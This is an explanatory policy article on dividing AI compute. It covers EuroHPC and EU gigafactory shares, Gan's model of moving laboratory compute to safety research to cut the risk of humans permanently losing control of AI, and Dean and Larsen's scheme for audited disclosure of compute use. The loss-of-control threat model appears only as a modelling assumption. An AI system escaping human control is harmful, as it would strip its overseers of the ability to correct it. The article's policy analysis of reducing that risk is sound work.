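According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the EU body manages 35% of the capacity of its smaller "petascale" supercomputers and up to 50% of the larger "pre-exascale" ones. The countries and centres that host them keep the rest. Researchers across the participating countries can apply for the EU's share, even if their own country has no supercomputer. Under rules that member states agreed on in 2024, the EU can pay up to half the purchase cost of newer supercomputers designed for AI, according to EU Reporter.

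The EU's share will be smaller at the planned "AI gigafactories", which are meant to train and run very large models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match that, and a consortium that will usually include private companies covers the remaining investment and the running costs. The EU and the states get access time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU paid 17% and the states together paid 17%, each side would get 17% of the time and the consortium would control the other 66%.

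The Commission has talked of gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips. The EU's share of one would equal 17,000 chips working full time, barely enough for the 16,000-chip training run. Supporting a frontier developer from that share would leave almost none of it for anyone else.

National and European bodies both influence where the gigafactories are built. A government must commit funding before the call for proposals opens, and the location becomes final when the governing board approves the selection results, according to EuroHPC JU. The board also sets the conditions for using the EU's computing time, which is free for public bodies and for small companies' innovation work. If one type of user gets far too much of that time compared with demand, the board must correct the imbalance. Access agreements with organisations outside the EU that might threaten its strategic interests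 need approval from the Commission and the states that paid for the site.

EuroHPC divides new machines among states without taking compute away from any of them, and a state that dislikes its share can buy more elsewhere. The programme is therefore a good model for countries that want to share the benefits of AI, but it offers little guidance on the most difficult part of allocation, which is persuading a country to accept less compute than it could afford.

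### Dividing compute inside a laboratory

Governments could also leave national totals alone and regulate what developers do with their compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability research produces stronger models, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Over 18 months, the laboratory progresses from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. With the initial shares, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period in the model.

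The 18-month and 75% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan explores what would follow if they were right, and also tries a starting risk of 25%.

In the model, the pace of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets. Halving its share reduces its pace to 71% of what it would otherwise have been at the same stage. The laboratory then finishes 4.1 months late, and the delay would be 7.5 months if its total compute weren't growing. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half also follows a square root. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning compared with the start is

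½ + ½√(s/5)

Raising s from 5 to 14.8 speeds up learning by 36%. The laboratory's learning reduces all later risk by the same proportion, so early learning is especially valuable.

The extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan's regulator tries to minimise the risk without reducing customers' services beyond a set limit. In the main case, that limit is 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. The table compares the starting point with three policies that reach the limit.

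| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial shares throughout | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant shares, customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Constant shares, research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers give up compute early, then get it back | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |

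Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better models and may also wait longer for the chips freed when capability research ends.

Whether customers should give up compute depends mainly on how many of those chips they could use. In the main case, they should give it up if they could use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's total after the research ends. Below that level, the compute should come from capability research instead. The third policy in the table is the best set of constant shares if customers can never use more than 45%.

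The last policy does better than either set of constant shares because it concentrates safety work at the beginning. Customers also lose less then, because the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them. A more finely adjusted schedule of the same kind lowers the risk to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous version.

Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on their starting shares. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, some should be taken from it, however many chips customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and some safety work,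 so capability research's share could be below 64%. A larger limit on lost services also favours taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

The model's risk levels depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches its goal. In one version where the danger continues, a policy of constant shares still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model also contains only one laboratory. It represents a foreign competitor only as a 12-month limit on how late any new capability can be, and this competitor never reacts to what the laboratory does.

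A government worried about foreign competitors might therefore prefer to take compute from customers, because that wouldn't slow its developers down. It might prefer this even more if many customers lived abroad. But the policy in the table that takes compute from research delays progress by little more than a month.

### Publishing how companies use their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests how a regulator could see these shares. Companies would record details of every job, such as who ran it, on which chips and for how long. They would convert the time to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and decide which jobs helped make AI more capable. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with their methods and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor would check the results.

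One of their example disclosures has 64% of compute going to capability research and 19% to customers. Another 2% serves customers but also produces training material for new models, bringing the capability total to 66%. Misuse monitoring and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capability work takes 20% and customers get 51%. If research pace scaled with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a cut from 66% to 20% would reduce the pace to about 55% of its earlier level.

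Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Gan shows that when safety work also advances capabilities, a fixed split can perform much worse than one chosen by a regulator who knew about the overlap. Counting all such work as capability research is cautious, but it could discourage companies from doing some useful safety work. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from the remaining research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, so that outsiders could judge the classification.

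National authorities can best enforce a required split of compute or honest disclosure, because they already have legal power over the companies. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation with stronger penalties. The European Commission could ask for similar figures from companies that sell models in Europe, but it would probably need a new law to dictate how those companies divide their compute.

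An international body could define the categories and the conversion rates between chips, so that figures from different countries were comparable, and check samples of the records. Ordering a laboratory to move compute from one use to another would require supranational powers that the United States and China show no sign of granting. A treaty between them could still set minimum shares of compute for safety research and leave each government to impose them. Each government would want proof that the other's companies were complying, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to count chips.

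Companies don't yet keep the records that even a national regulator would need. According to Gan, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety was based on best-effort labels from a single week. The voluntary White House agreement of September 2026 doesn't set any amount of compute for safety research.
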